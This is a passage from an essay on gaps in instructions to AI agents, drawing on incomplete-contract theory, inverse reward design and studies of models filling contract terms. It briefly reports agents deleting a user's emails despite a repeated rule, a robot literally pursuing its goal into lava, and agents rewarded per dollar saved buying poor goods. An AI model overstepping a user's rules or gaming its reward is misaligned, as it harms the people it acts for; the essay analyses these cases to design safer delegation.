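Economists call an agreement that covers every possible situation a complete contingent contract, and hardly anyone can write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties probably didn't mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

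People leave such gaps because they can't foresee everything, because thinking and drafting take effort, or because a court couldn't verify some of the facts. They may also plan to settle a point later, when they know more. The same reasons explain many gaps in instructions to software. For example, few people asking an agent to buy a desk would bother to write down what should happen if the total came to $510.

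Human contracts work anyway because norms and courts fill many of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot and a person, each rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't account for vases. The person walks around it. The person's contract doesn't mention vases either, but it contains an implied term against breaking things, and a worker who ignores that term may owe damages, lose the job or feel ashamed.

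*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives a similar example from travel. A contract requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match, so an agent can satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. A human travel agent would supply the missing requirement without thinking about it.

One objection is that norms depend on the situation. The vase may be sacred, or the boxes may contain urgent medical supplies. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield agree, and think that building a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They want machines to predict how a community would judge an action in its context. They accept that fines and lost reputation don't transfer easily to software, and suggest making predicted disapproval count against an action when the agent decides what to do.

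A harder problem is that only the user may know what an instruction meant. No norm determines whether a particular shopper meant 300 yuan as a ceiling. Legal scholars have long worried, similarly, that when a contract's wording doesn't settle a question, a judge has little evidence of what the parties wanted and relies on personal preferences instead.

Arbel and Hoffman tested that worry in *Generative Gap Filling* (2026). They took real contracts, hid a term that the parties had negotiated, and asked lay readers, experienced lawyers and language models to predict it from the rest. Lay readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from chance. Lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%. When the researchers reversed the direction of a contract's other terms, the models' predictions changed accordingly, so the models weren't relying only on market practice.

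This is good evidence that a model can fill many gaps, but it applies less well to a shopping request. About two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals, and accuracy fell to about 60% when the parties had chosen something unusual. A contract also provides pages of context, while a budget may be a single sentence. Shoppers will probably do well if their wishes are ordinary, but they have more reason to spell out unusual ones.

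Agents that write their own contracts also leave gaps. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, the models left out contingencies they could have expressed in words, and got less value from their contracts than a simple program that made concessions.

### Treating the instruction as evidence

Norms indicate what people in general would want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead tries to infer what one designer wanted. It treats the designer's written goal as evidence of the intended one, and considers which situations the designer had in mind when writing it.

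Their central assumption is that a designer tends to choose a goal that works well in the situations considered at the time:

P(written goal | intended goal) ∝ exp(β × intended value of the resulting behaviour)

The value comes from how the agent would behave in those original situations. The number β represents how reliably the designer picks a good goal. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each intended goal, given the goal the designer picked.

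In a simplified example, an assistant buying furniture finds the rule "at most $500 per payment" and compares it with "at most $500 in total", which the person could have written instead. Before taking the choice of rule into account, the assistant gives equal odds to two meanings, $500 per item and $500 in all. Buying a $300 desk and a $300 chair is worth 10 if the limit is per item and −10 if it covers the total. Buying the desk alone is worth 4 either way, and β is 0.1.

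| What the person had in mind when writing the rule | Chance of this rule if they meant a total | Chance of this rule if they meant per item | Chance they meant a total, given the rule | Expected value of buying both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| errands with one purchase | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| errands with two purchases, like this one | 20% | 65% | 23% | 5.3 |

With one purchase, both rules lead to the same behaviour, so the person's choice between them isn't evidence of what they meant. The assistant should buy only the desk, since 4 is better than 0. With two purchases, someone who meant a total would probably have noticed the problem and chosen the other rule, so the per-payment rule is decent evidence of the per-item meaning, and buying both has the higher expected value.

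The paper compares this to how people understand language. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" usually infers that not all are, because the speaker could easily have said "all". By the same reasoning, a shopper who says "around 300" instead of "no more than 300" probably didn't mean just an upper limit.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target. Its designer had considered only dirt and grass, but the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that followed its written goal literally often drove through the lava. With inverse reward design, the robot treated the goal as unreliable about lava and mostly avoided it. The method also worked when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava, but it did much worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into known types.

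The robot's caution came from planning for the worst plausible goal. This has an acknowledged limitation: the robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. In the furniture example, a worst-case planner buys only the desk in both rows, even when buying both items is the better bet. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to calculate a cautious plan, such as comparing each option with a familiar baseline. These methods change how cautious the agent is, but an agent that avoids uncertainty will still miss some good options.

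It is better for the assistant to ask which meaning is right, and the original paper predicted that follow-up questions would be key. If the assistant can find out before buying, the expected value rises from 4 to 7 in the first row and from 5.3 to 8.6 in the second. In either case, a question is worth asking if it costs less than about 3.

The method also assumes that the true goal is among those the agent considers, that goals have a simple mathematical form, and that designers' errors follow a simple pattern. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the assumption about form and requires only that the agent can calculate probabilities over the possible goals. But the agent can't infer "$500, and not a cent to that shop" if that isn't one of the goals it considers. The method also doesn't help when the rule is right but the records are incomplete, as with the two merchants.

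### Can the loss ever fall to zero?

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that agents that communicate in words can never eliminate the loss. They measure it as the squared difference between one agent's internal state and the state another agent reconstructs from its message, added up over all messages. Their claim has three premises:

1. Turning an internal state into words is many-to-one, so different states can produce the same sentence.
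2. Language is ambiguous, so the receiver can recover the state only approximately.
3. The agents use standard methods of reading and writing text, with no added structure and no interface that can reverse the translation exactly.

The paper gives no proof, but the core of the claim is easy to check. Suppose two states, 1 and −1, are equally common and produce the same sentence. The receiver's best guess is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 every time. Even a more capable receiver would need more information to do better.

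The cases support the first two premises. A shopper can say "around 300 yuan" to mean a price range, a firm ceiling or a soft ceiling. The sugar order shows how two honest parties can read the same letter differently. Zhou, Feng and colleagues also expect errors to build up over successive messages, much as rules disappeared over successive summaries in the compaction experiments.

The third premise fails for many budgets. AP2's mandates add structure, and a $100 limit can reach both merchants exactly. Together the merchants still approve $120, so communicating the limit perfectly isn't enough. The share order was also structured, but its "Quantity" field carried the exact number in the wrong unit. In the shirt case, the retailer never received the ban in any form, so how it was worded made no difference.

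More importantly, their measure counts everything in the sender's internal state, whereas a budget rule has to capture only one part of it. The rule "total at most 500" leaves out why the buyer wants a desk but states the limit in full. Specification loss can therefore be zero even when their measure isn't. Clear answers to a few questions, such as whether the limit applies to each item or to all of them together, can settle what a budget phrase means, but the principal may never have thought about the question that matters.

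Zhou, Feng and colleagues would like agents to exchange structured internal states instead of sentences. They recognise that people need language to inspect and debug these systems, and leave open how to combine language with structured states. Exchanging such states might help a planner and a booking agent coordinate, but it would be a poor way to pass on a spending limit, because the principal couldn't read the message and notice a mistake.

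### More rules or more discretion?

The best argument for formal rules is that they work whatever the agent is like. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) favours governing agents through contracts because this removes "any dependence on AI agent benevolence or preference". A hard cap on total spending stops a payment that would exceed it, whether the agent has misread the request, forgotten it, fallen under an attacker's control or broken a promise for convenience, and nobody has to work out the cause first.

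The best argument for discretion is that a rule covers only what somebody thought of and could measure. The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) observes that employers don't pay doctors or software engineers by the piece, because nobody can measure the quality of such complex work, and rely largely on professional standards that these workers have internalized. The law also leaves room for judgement. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that the law deals with incomplete instructions partly through rules about what authority they reasonably imply.

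Rules can even make the unmeasured parts of a job worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom on why a school might pay teachers a fixed salary. Rewarding test scores would draw effort away from creative problem-solving. Similarly, a shopping agent rewarded for every dollar it saves may buy a chair that breaks. A spending cap avoids this distortion if the agent gets no reward for spending less than the cap.

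The evidence supports giving agents more discretion over interpretation than over enforcement. Models were better than lawyers at predicting missing contract terms, but in the re-created inbox they sometimes deleted emails even after the user had repeated the rule. An agent should therefore be allowed to act more strictly than its rules require, for example by rejecting a hotel on the wrong dates or pausing before a second $300 purchase, but not to loosen them. This restriction loses little, because most useful judgement in shopping or travel takes place within the budget.

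It does leave the cases where breaking the rule would be better, such as a perfect desk and chair for $510. Economists who study incomplete contracts argue that someone must have authority to decide what the contract doesn't cover, and that it should usually be the party whose decisions most affect the joint result. The buyer is the obvious choice to decide on an extra $10, since the agent can't know what else that money is for. A buyer who doesn't want to be interrupted can delegate the decision in advance, for example by allowing up to $520 if the alternative is to go without a chair. The payment service can enforce the $520 limit, and the agent can judge whether the condition applies.
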